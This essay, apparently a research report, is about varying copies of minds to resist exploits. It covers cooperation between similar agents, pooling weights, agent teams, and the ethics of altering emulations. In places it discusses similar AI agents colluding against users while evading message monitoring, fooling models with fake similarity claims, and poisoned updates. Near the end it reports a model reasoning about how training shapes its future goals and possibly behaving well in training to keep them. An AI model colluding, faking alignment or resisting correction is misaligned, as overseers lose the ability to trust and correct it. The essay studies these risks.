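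A causal reasoner counts only what its choice causes. Its choice doesn't affect the other copy's, so the reasoner treats the chance p that the other cooperates as fixed. Cooperating then earns 3p and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), which is always 1 + p more. Since q doesn't appear in this comparison, a causal reasoner defects even against an exact copy. The copy reasons the same way, so both get 1. Philosophers still disagree about which kind of reasoning is right. If the template is a causal reasoner, making its copies different loses no cooperation in this game, because they were already defecting.

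An owner wants a high q and a low transfer rate. These goals are compatible in principle, because two variants can agree about when to cooperate and still fall for different exploits. A compromised copy that still looks like the others is more of a problem, because they will expect it to choose as they do and will cooperate with it. It can then defect and get 5 while each of them gets 0.

### What small differences do

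*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that are similar but not identical. Two owners each send an agent to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent sees a number measuring how different the two agents are, and cooperates only if the number is no higher than a threshold its owner has set. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. In one example, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

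If both owners choose a threshold of 1, the agents always cooperate and get 3 each. Suppose one owner lowers theirs to 0.9, hoping to gain from a few defections. The gap is now 0.1, so that owner's agent defects 20% of the time, but the other agent also sees a larger difference and defects 10% of the time. The owner gains 0.2 from the first change and loses 0.3 from the second. Even an owner who reasons causally therefore has no reason to lower the threshold, because changing one agent causes the other to respond differently.

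This kind of cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Always defecting is also stable for both agents, as is sharing a lower threshold and cooperating only some of the time. Cooperation also depends on the measurement error. If the errors follow a bell curve, mutual cooperation gives each agent only 2 and a lone defector gets 3, then no stable pair of thresholds makes the agents cooperate more than half the time, even if they are identical.

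Oesterheld and colleagues also trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex version of the game, in which both networks get −1 if they fully cooperate and −5 if they fully defect. In 26 runs without preparation, the networks generally learned to defect. In another 28 runs, each network was first trained to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. After further training against each other, 26 of these pairs still partly cooperated, and the average score over all 28 was about −2.77. The two networks in a pair had different random starting weights, so agents don't need to be copies to cooperate this way. But these networks needed suitable training first, and they later lost some of their cooperation.

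### Language models told that they face a copy

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent language models usually defect when they play such a game once. Telling them how similar the other player is can change that. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models that another player's decision-making was between 0% and 100% similar to theirs. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, where it did so 70% of the time, but its cooperation fell to zero as similarity rose further.

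In this version, mutual cooperation paid 2, mutual defection 1, and a lone defector 3. An agent that treats its choice as evidence should start cooperating when the stated similarity reaches 75%. But the models that calculated an expected payoff mostly assumed that a partner who didn't match their choice would defect. That assumption lowers the threshold to 50% here, and from 5/7 to 1/3 in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Whether variants cooperate could therefore depend a lot on what each one expects from a variant that thinks differently.

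For cooperation, being the same model seems to matter less than expecting to decide alike. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) analyzed over 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that they cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy whose choices did. Agents may not need to be told about the similarity. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that agents that plan ahead settle into stable cooperation by working out that their partner behaves as they do. Both results are encouraging for variants, which could differ in many ways and still make the same choice about whether to cooperate.

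Telling models that they are playing against themselves has had inconsistent effects on cooperation. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four older models play 20 rounds of a game in which each player gets 10 points a round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grows by 60% and the players split it equally. Being told that they were playing themselves changed the models' contributions by up to 4 points, but the direction depended on the model and the instructions. In one set of two-player games, it generally led three of the four models to give less if instructed to put collective welfare first and more if instructed to be selfish. In games between four real copies, Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction gave up to about 2.5 points more when it was told it was playing itself.

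Models are also easy to mislead about similarity. Kundu and colleagues told five models that their similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how a player will choose. Only two of the five recognized that the score was noise, and even they often cooperated when it reached 100%. An attacker could therefore win a copy's cooperation with a fake certificate of similarity. Kundu and colleagues also found cooperation much harder with three players than with two, which suggests that large populations relying on similarity alone may struggle to cooperate.

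### Pooling what copies learn

Patel expects the central mind of an automated firm to keep sending out specialized copies and reabsorbing what they learn. With neural networks, the simplest way to try to combine what the copies learn is to average their parameters. This often works for networks fine-tuned from one template, because each unit keeps roughly the same role in all of them.

Averaging the weights of separately trained networks usually fails. Suppose a tiny network computes the absolute value of a number by adding the outputs of two units. The first has a weight of 1 and passes on positive inputs, and the second has a weight of −1 and passes on negative inputs with the sign reversed. A second network does the same job with the units in the opposite order. Averaging the weights gives (1 − 1)/2 = 0 for both units, so the combined network always outputs zero. If the units of one network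 are first swapped to match the other, the averaged network works perfectly. Large networks can be matched in a similar way, but the match is rarely exact, since a unit in one may have no counterpart in the other. Networks with different architectures don't have matching lists of weights to average.

An owner who varies copies with light noise can keep most of the benefit of pooling but should average only what the copies have learned. If variant i starts with weights θ + σεᵢ and learning changes them by Δᵢ, averaging the full weights of 100 variants shrinks the noise to a tenth of its original strength and makes the population nearly uniform again. The owner can instead average the changes and add the result to each variant:

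θ + σεᵢ + (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ)/k

Each variant then keeps its own noise. But a lesson that only one of the k copies learned survives at 1/k of its strength, so the owner may have to add rare lessons at greater strength and check that they don't interfere with the rest.

Variants trained from scratch generally each need their own updates. Fixing a bad habit in 100 of them would take about 100 rounds of further training, followed by 100 sets of tests. The owner could also have one variant write down what it learned for the others to read, which works between very different minds but is slower.

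Fast updates also bring risks, because a poisoned change that fits every variant can corrupt all of them at once. An owner could limit how much any one copy contributes and test each update on a few variants first. Nobody knows whether pooling parameters would work for emulations. Two recent copies of one brain would have nearly identical synapses, but averaging two different memories might not produce a meaningful one.

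### One agent for everyone or one for each person

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent serving several people with a team in which each person had their own agent. The people shared a scarce resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The table gives results for two Claude models when the team's agents could message one another. The figures for the first two tasks are percentages of the best possible result. The clinic figures show how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

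| Task | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Finishing code before a release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Booking urgent patients | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In a fourth task, which involved group meals and travel, the single agent honored one person's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

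Part of the problem was that nobody took charge. In the budget task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Messages also went unread. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the final order had nearly always been sent the special request, but the message had reached its working context before it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases.

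Better organization fixed much of this. In the clinic, a few extra instructions, including one to book the patient before ending the call, raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the single agent's. For group bookings, Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which teams had failed. Opus 5 teams honored the request in 45.5% of reruns with no changes and in 73.1% of reruns in which software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

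This study provides little evidence of how much deliberate variation would harm coordination. Paliskara and colleagues report results for one model at a time, so each team seems to have consisted of copies, and they don't compare these teams with mixed ones. The agents also worked for different people, whereas copies with one employer might have fewer conflicts. The results do show that running on the same model isn't enough to make agents coordinate well. An unread message does the same harm whether a copy or a variant sent it, and the remedies don't depend on identical minds.

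### When easy coordination is a danger

People outside a group of copies may not want it to coordinate well. Shulman describes emulations with matching, stable values that could act together without laws or contracts, for instance to limit their own numbers and keep their wages high. In another example, either of two powers could destroy the other but would lose 90% of its own population by attacking. Self-concerned individuals would see that loss as a catastrophe, but a group whose members think of themselves as replaceable might accept it and make new copies afterward.

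Staffing an institution with identical copies also removes a safeguard that comes from having many different people. Suppose an illegal order needs ten officials to go along with it, and each has a 50% chance of agreeing. The order succeeds half the time if the officials are identical copies who respond identically, but only about once in a thousand times if they decide independently. Variants of one template would fall in between. Monitoring the officials' messages might not expose coordination between identical copies, since each could work out what the others would do without asking. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar AI agents could collude against their users in this way.

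Robin Hanson's blog post *Cooperate or Specialize* compares clans of copies with strong family clans. Family members cooperate well, but strong clans encouraged nepotism and discouraged people from moving to new cities and jobs. Modern institutions gave up some of that cooperation in exchange for flexibility and specialization. Hanson expects societies of emulations to be similarly wary of clans of copies.

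Variation that makes ten officials unlikely to agree to a bad order may also make them slow to agree to a good one. Shulman suggests that trustworthy copies could help enforce treaties. Two rival states could send joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side, and any member could raise the alarm. Each state would trust its own copies, and neither could control the inspection because the teams would be mixed.

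### Keeping variants working together

Shared protocols are probably the best place to start. These rules for handing over work, reading messages and settling disputes can work between minds that have little in common. Tewolde and colleagues compared several mechanisms for getting selfish agents to cooperate. In Kundu and colleagues' ranking of the results, contracts did best, ahead of mediators, reputations and repeated games. But every variant follows the same protocol, so a forged handover note in the right format could fool all of them. Ordinary software should therefore check who sent it.

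Common goals can remove the conflict. If both players in the first prisoner's dilemma care only about their combined payoff, cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 when the other cooperates, and from 2 to 5 when the other defects. Even a causal reasoner then cooperates, however different the players are. But the owner has to give the variants such a goal and confirm that they have it. A common goal also creates a shared vulnerability, because an argument that a harmful act would serve the group could appeal to every variant.

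Mixed teams protect better against a single exploit, but choosing their members takes more care. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had 25 models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Anthropic's models cooperated 69% to 72% of the time and Google's between 8% and 57%, so a team of models from different companies could easily pair a trusting model with one that exploits it. Variants of one template would probably be easier to match for cooperativeness, especially if the owner tested that separately from resistance to attack.

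An owner could copy a mixed team instead of building each one from scratch. Patel, like Hanson, imagines employers copying whole teams. The owner could let ten variants work together until they knew one another's habits, then copy the team a thousand times. Every team would have the same ten sets of weaknesses, but if an exploit worked on only one variant, each team would still have nine unaffected members who knew how that one normally behaved.

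## Consent and identity when a person's copies are altered

If the copies are emulations, every variant is a person whose mind someone deliberately changed. A doctor needs a patient's consent before altering the patient's mind with drugs or surgery, so the owner of the copies would presumably need someone's consent too. It could come from the original person before the scan, from an unaltered copy just before its change, or from the variant afterward. Philosophers seem to have written little about altering copies for security, so most of the relevant arguments come from work on brain emulation, AI and personal identity.

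### Who could agree, and when

Suppose the payroll clerk agrees, before the scan, to a thousand copies with small random changes in temperament. The owner will shift each copy's anxiety, trust, patience, sociability and persistence. Each shift is drawn from a bell curve narrow enough that the clerk's friends would barely notice a typical change.

The clerk can take months to decide and ask anyone for advice, but is consenting to odds without knowing how each copy will turn out. Among a thousand copies, about 13 will have at least one trait shifted by more than three standard deviations. Suppose each copy also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of severe depression. The clerk might reasonably accept that risk in an operation on themselves, but a thousand copies would include one severely depressed person on average. That person will remember accepting the risk, even though the clerk who accepted it has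 a different future.

An unaltered copy could decide for itself whether to be changed, although, as Chomanski (2022) points out in *Sims and Vulnerability*, an emulation can't accept or refuse its own creation. But the copy may be afraid to refuse a change. Chomanski starts from Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which you are vulnerable to someone if you need a thing to live well, can get it only from them, and they are free to withhold it. A copy needs computing time, and if the owner might delete copies that refuse, its agreement means very little.

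If the copy says no, the owner could also reset it, reword the question and ask again until some wording works, and that wording will probably work on the other 999. A thief with a stolen copy would rehearse a fraud in the same way, and consent obtained like this is an exploit. An honest owner would ask once and let an independent person choose the words.

Only the altered copy knows what the change feels like, but the change may have affected its judgment. A copy made more trusting and less anxious is more likely to approve of the change, whatever the owner did to it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that people may not foresee the drawbacks of changing their motives, and may then refuse to change back because their new motives make them want to stay as they are. They also doubt that informed consent is enough when an unusually compliant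 person can be copied into "an enormous exploited underclass". An owner looking for volunteers has a strong incentive to pick such a person.

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) make similar objections using a thought experiment about an emulation named Emma. A company called OpenMind builds Emma from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers, then adjusts, tests and resets her over millions of subjective years until she is useful and safe. If the process produces her willingness, she can't have consented to it before it began. Her mind also changes so much that agreeing at one stage doesn't show she would agree at the next. They add that consent to a serious harm needs stronger evidence when the harm mainly benefits others, as when someone gives a kidney to a stranger.

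The clerk's case is better than Emma's because the clerk has a settled mind before anyone changes it and the copies themselves gain some protection. Still, an owner would probably need all three kinds of consent. The clerk can permit the copying and set limits, each copy can accept or refuse its own change, and each variant can withdraw later. Even 950 variants that approve can't consent for 50 that object.

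### Whether a variant is still the clerk

How much the clerk can agree to depends partly on whether the variants are the same person as the clerk. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether a nearly exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one.

According to psychological continuity theories, a later person is you if their memories, intentions and character developed from yours in the right way. A small shift in patience leaves nearly all of that intact. But the thousand copies can't all be the clerk, because one could die while another lived. So these theories usually add that you survive only if you have a single successor.

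Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), thought this showed that identity isn't what matters. If one copy would preserve everything the clerk cares about in surviving, making a second copy can't take that away. Parfit thought the psychological links themselves matter, and these can run from one person to many successors and can be strong or weak. Two stages of a life are strongly connected if the number of direct links between them, such as memories and lasting intentions, is at least half the number people normally have from one day to the next.

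Repeated changes to a copy are hard to judge. Suppose each change leaves 90% of the psychological links in place. After seven changes about 48% remain, which is less than half, so the last version is no longer strongly connected to the first, even though each version is strongly connected to the one before. Parfit held that there may be no fact about exactly when the original person is gone.

Other views tie a person to a living body or a working brain. Bernard Williams argued for them in 1970 with a thought experiment. Suppose you are told that you will be tortured tomorrow, after your memories have been replaced with someone else's. Most people would still be afraid, which suggests that they expect to be the one tortured. On these views, even a faithful emulation of the clerk was never the clerk. It may still be one individual for as long as the same hardware runs it, though it is unclear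 what should count as a body for software. Bostrom and Shulman disagree, and hold that a person can survive as an emulation, much like waking from a coma.

| View | One small change | One large change | Many small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | The same person goes on, if there is only one successor | A new person may begin | The same person can go on, if each step is small |
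| Parfit | Nearly everything that matters survives | Little of it survives | What matters fades by degrees |
| Body or brain | The copy isn't the clerk, but stays the same individual | The same individual bears the change | The same individual bears every change |

Parfit's view seems the most useful here because it allows the clerk's authority to vary by degree. The clerk can speak for a copy with slightly less patience almost as well as for their own future self, but much less well for a copy with different values. But the changes the clerk has most authority to approve probably protect least, since they leave a copy's values and habits of reasoning nearly intact. If the body or brain view is right, every copy is someone else, and the clerk's role is closer to that of a parent deciding for a child than a patient consenting to their own treatment.

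Random changes also add up because they only partly cancel out. After 100 rounds, a trait has typically moved ten times as far as after one. An owner who regularly replaces variants should therefore make each new one from the template, not from the variant it replaces.

### Whether a variant can complain about being made

A copy altered at random might come out badly anxious and object to the change. Its owner could reply that the copy would never have existed if the random numbers had been different, so the change can't have left it worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. In Parfit's best-known example, a 14-year-old girl has a child and gives it a poor start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, so the one she has can't say that waiting would have been better for it.

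The owner's reply works only if the variant is someone new, which is doubtful if the change was small. People who become anxious after an illness are still themselves, and they can say that the illness harmed them. On the psychological views, variant 417 can say much the same about its alteration. It can also point out that the owner could have used the same random numbers at half strength, giving θ + ½σε instead of θ + σε. The resulting variant looks more like a milder version of the same person than like a stranger.

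Timing makes the reply look even weaker. An owner who starts a copy, lets it run for a minute and then alters it is altering somebody who already exists. If the owner instead alters the stored file before starting it, perhaps nobody exists to be harmed. But both methods produce almost the same anxious person, so it would be strange if the second fully excused the owner.

If the changes are large, the owner may be right that the variant is a new person, but creators can act wrongly without making anyone worse off. According to *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, it is generally unethical to create a person whose life can be expected not to be worth living. Creators also have some reason to choose the possible mind with the best expected life, and a duty to make fair provision for the minds they do create. The clerk's owner therefore needs a reason to prefer a noisy variant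 to a plain copy. Security could be such a reason, since the reason to choose the best expected life can be outweighed, but it wouldn't excuse more noise than the defense needs.

Good lives among the other variants may not make up for the bad ones. Shulman and Bostrom describe "asymmetric" views, on which we have strong reasons to avoid creating bad lives but no matching reason to create good ones. On some of these views, 990 contented variants do nothing to justify creating ten miserable ones. Other asymmetric views allow good new lives to offset bad ones, as does simply adding up well-being.

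Bradley and Saad consider a version of the owner's reply for Emma. OpenMind might say that her life is good overall and that, since safety testing was necessary, the realistic alternative was never creating her. It could also give her extra pleasure to make up for the tests. Bradley and Saad answer that companies probably wouldn't pay for this, just as most farmers don't give their animals good lives before slaughter. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who notes that you can't justify stealing $1,000 from a colleague by pointing out that you supported her raise. Treating a later Emma well also doesn't benefit an earlier one.

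The owner of the clerk's copies has an even weaker excuse than OpenMind. A copy of the clerk works without alteration, so the realistic alternative to variant 417 was an unaltered copy.

### Variants that come out impaired

Nobody can tell in advance what a random change will do to a mind, so the owner has to run variants to test them, and some will be confused, distressed or disabled. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes treating emulated animals by analogy with real ones, and he is similarly cautious about people. In a passage quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he argues that if it would be wrong to let a biological patient die, it would be wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. He adds that this could leave us with many emulated "patients" who need a lot of resources and have no realistic chance of a cure.

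The number of impaired variants could grow quickly. Suppose 2% of new variants are impaired. An owner who needs 1,000 healthy variants would have to make about 1,020, leaving about 20 who need care. If the owner replaced the whole set every week, the impaired variants would outnumber the working ones within a year. The healthy variants that the owner retired would also have a claim to care.

The owner could delete impaired variants. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that emulations can have "partial deaths", as when a destroyed emulation restored from a backup loses only its most recent memories. If an altered copy is still the clerk, and the owner deletes it after an hour's test and goes back to the unaltered state, the clerk loses one hour, but if the change made a new person, that person's whole life lasted an hour. Short tests therefore seem fairly harmless for small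 changes and much more troubling for large ones, which are also more likely to go wrong.

Bradley and Saad regard deleting the early Emmas as destroying many distinct people. They argue that OpenMind can't plead self-defense, since most of those Emmas were too confused to threaten anyone and OpenMind had made them knowing the risks. Its best defense is that they were better off dead than enduring what it was doing to them, but OpenMind can't use that defense without admitting that it wronged them in other ways. An owner who deletes a suffering variant out of mercy is in much the same position, although deletion may still be the kindest choice left.

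Storing the variant postpones the decision. This could be cheap for noisy variants, since the owner can rebuild one exactly from the template, the random numbers and a record of everything it experienced. Bostrom and Shulman recommend keeping this kind of information for today's most advanced AI systems, and think spending about 0.1% of the systems' running costs on it might be reasonable. Sandberg is unsure whether it would be right to store a damaged emulation while people work on a better version. Bradley and Saad ask what would stop somebody from eventually deleting the backups. Even so, storage looks better than deletion for a variant in pain, because it stops the pain and keeps a cure possible.

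Repairing a variant may be easier than repairing brain damage in a person. If the variant began as the template θ plus noise σε, and learning then changed its parameters by Δ, the owner can subtract the noise to get θ + Δ, the template plus what the variant learned. This could fail if the noise was strong, because what the variant learned may work only in combination with that noise. The owner also has to keep the random numbers, and a thief who stole them and the template would know each variant's exact starting parameters.

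An impaired variant may be unable to say whether it consents. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports a talk in which Sandberg raised this problem. It also quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who compares the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists had deliberately created with disabilities to study them. Metzinger adds that the machines would have nobody to represent them on an ethics committee.

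An unaltered copy of the clerk could represent an impaired variant better than most patients are represented, because it knows what the clerk valued, shares the clerk's memories and can talk to the variant. But it works for the same owner, so someone independent should have the final say. The unaltered copy might also be too quick to pity a variant who is different and perfectly happy.

An owner can reduce the number of patients by starting with very weak noise, strengthening it slowly and stopping at the first sign of distress. Bostrom and Shulman mention the "three Rs" of animal research: replace animals where possible, reduce the number used and refine experiments so that they suffer less. For variants, that could mean testing on networks that nobody thinks are conscious before testing on people. The three Rs would also rule out making variants just to see what happens. Bradley and Saad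 think it is wrong to create an Emma solely to be tested, even if she deeply wants to be.

### Limits, refusals and filters

The clerk could set limits before the scan, for example by allowing changes to their patience but not to their love for their children. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest restricting some kinds of mental modification. Such limits are clear and don't depend on the judgment of an altered mind. However, random noise affects all of a mind's parameters, so it can't be confined to the traits the clerk allows to change. The owner could limit the strength of the noise and then test for the things the clerk cares about most. Training can target specific traits more precisely, though it also has side effects.

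A right to refuse or reverse a change protects better against unexpected effects. The Gizmodo article lists, among the rights of humanlike emulations, access to their own source code and a right not to have it changed against their will. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of a mind watch what a change does and then approve or veto it. This would guard against a variant approving a change only because the change made it agreeable. But a veto could also force a contented variant to be changed back against its wishes, which would be another alteration without consent. It seems fair to give the saved state a veto during a short trial and leave later decisions to the variant.

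Refusals weaken the defense. If 30% of the copies stay as they are and the transfer rate to the others is 0.1, an exploit built for the template works on 37% of the population. The split might be much more lopsided in practice, because copies who think alike will tend to give the same answer. An owner who respects refusals has to be ready for all thousand copies to refuse. The owner could then limit what the unaltered copies can do alone, or scan other volunteers to get variety without altering anybody.

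Changing the filters around a copy instead of its mind avoids most problems of consent and identity. The person stays the same, so nobody has to work out who consents for whom, and a copy that dislikes its filter can ask to have it removed. But filters do little against an exploit that depends on meaning, and a hidden filter would deceive the copy about its own world. An owner who respects the person would therefore first try filters that the copies can inspect, and alter minds only if a serious danger remained.

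Each of these rights depends on somebody being able to enforce it. Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to let a frozen embryo grow up, but only with an implant through which one man, Balthasar, can change the resulting person's personality or kill them. Accepting would be fine if everybody always acted justly and monstrous if everybody were cruel. Between those extremes, whether accepting is right depends on what stops Balthasar from abusing the implant. Chomanski concludes that several competing institutions would probably protect emulations better than one central authority. On that view, the clerk's copies would be safer if they could take their files to another company.

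### When every copy is in danger

Suppose someone finds an argument that turns any copy of the clerk into a thief, and it is spreading. Altering all the copies at once might stop it, but there may be no time to ask them. Bostrom and Shulman warn that security breaches in a digital society could lead to mass murder or the mass alteration of minds. The copies might well prefer a small change by the owner to a hostile one by an attacker.

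Bradley and Saad are skeptical of this kind of reasoning. People have excused many atrocities by saying that harming one group would protect another, so we should demand very strong reasons before harming some to benefit others. Companies can also create the emergency themselves. If each mistreats emulations because it fears a less ethical rival will get ahead, they all add to the race they fear. Similarly, the clerk's owner created the danger by choosing to make a thousand identical copies, and can hardly use it as an excuse.

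Unlike people in an epidemic, digital minds can be paused. The owner could stop every copy, start one in isolation from a state saved before the attack, explain the danger and ask whether it consents to being altered. The other copies would notice no delay. The earlier state is better to ask because a copy that has already heard the attacker's argument may refuse only on the attacker's instructions.

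Altering the copies without consent would therefore be justified in few cases. One might be when the copies are running a hospital or a power grid, pausing them would kill people, and no filter or backup system would work. Even then, the owner should make the smallest change that would help, and later reverse it for any copy that asks. Bostrom and Shulman think AI systems may be owed compensation for restrictions that protect the public, especially once the need for intense safety measures has passed. Copies altered in an emergency would have at least as good a claim to compensation.

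### What AI systems might have at stake

Companies already retrain AI models constantly without asking them. Bostrom and Shulman say that current training methods would be "extremely unethical if used on humans", because they involve no informed consent, frequent replacement and something like brainwashing. It isn't obvious that today's systems are conscious, but Bradley and Saad argue that even a 1% chance that an emulation like Emma has interests comparable to a human's would require OpenMind to justify how it treats her. They extend the argument to advanced AI systems trained in roughly the way current ones are.

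Building a new AI differs from altering the clerk because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, a machine lacks the natural starting point that a human child has. Programmers have to give it some preferences, so they may as well choose good ones. This is a reasonable defense of designing a template, but a weaker defense of diversifying an existing template, because the developer could leave it alone.

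A model could only give or refuse consent to training if it understood what training does. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) reports signs of such understanding. Højmark and Newman work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. While reading transcripts of routine tests, they noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions will shape future models. For example, it might consider that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later. Nobody had prompted it to think about this, and the tests didn't mention training or future models.

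GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, so its behavior doesn't show that it objects to being changed. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of attempts during training to work out how to score well. The behavior does suggest a practical problem for anyone testing variants, because a model that wants to keep its current goals could behave well during training to avoid having them changed, then pursue them afterward. Its apparent agreement to a change and its test results would both be hard to trust.

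Consent may also be the wrong starting point for minds so unlike ours. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticizes Bostrom and Shulman's list as too anthropomorphic, like an adaptation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to beings it wasn't written for. That criticism is somewhat persuasive for a language model, which may have no settled sense of which changes it would survive. It is much less persuasive for the clerk's copies, who would remember being human and could say what they wanted in the clerk's own words.
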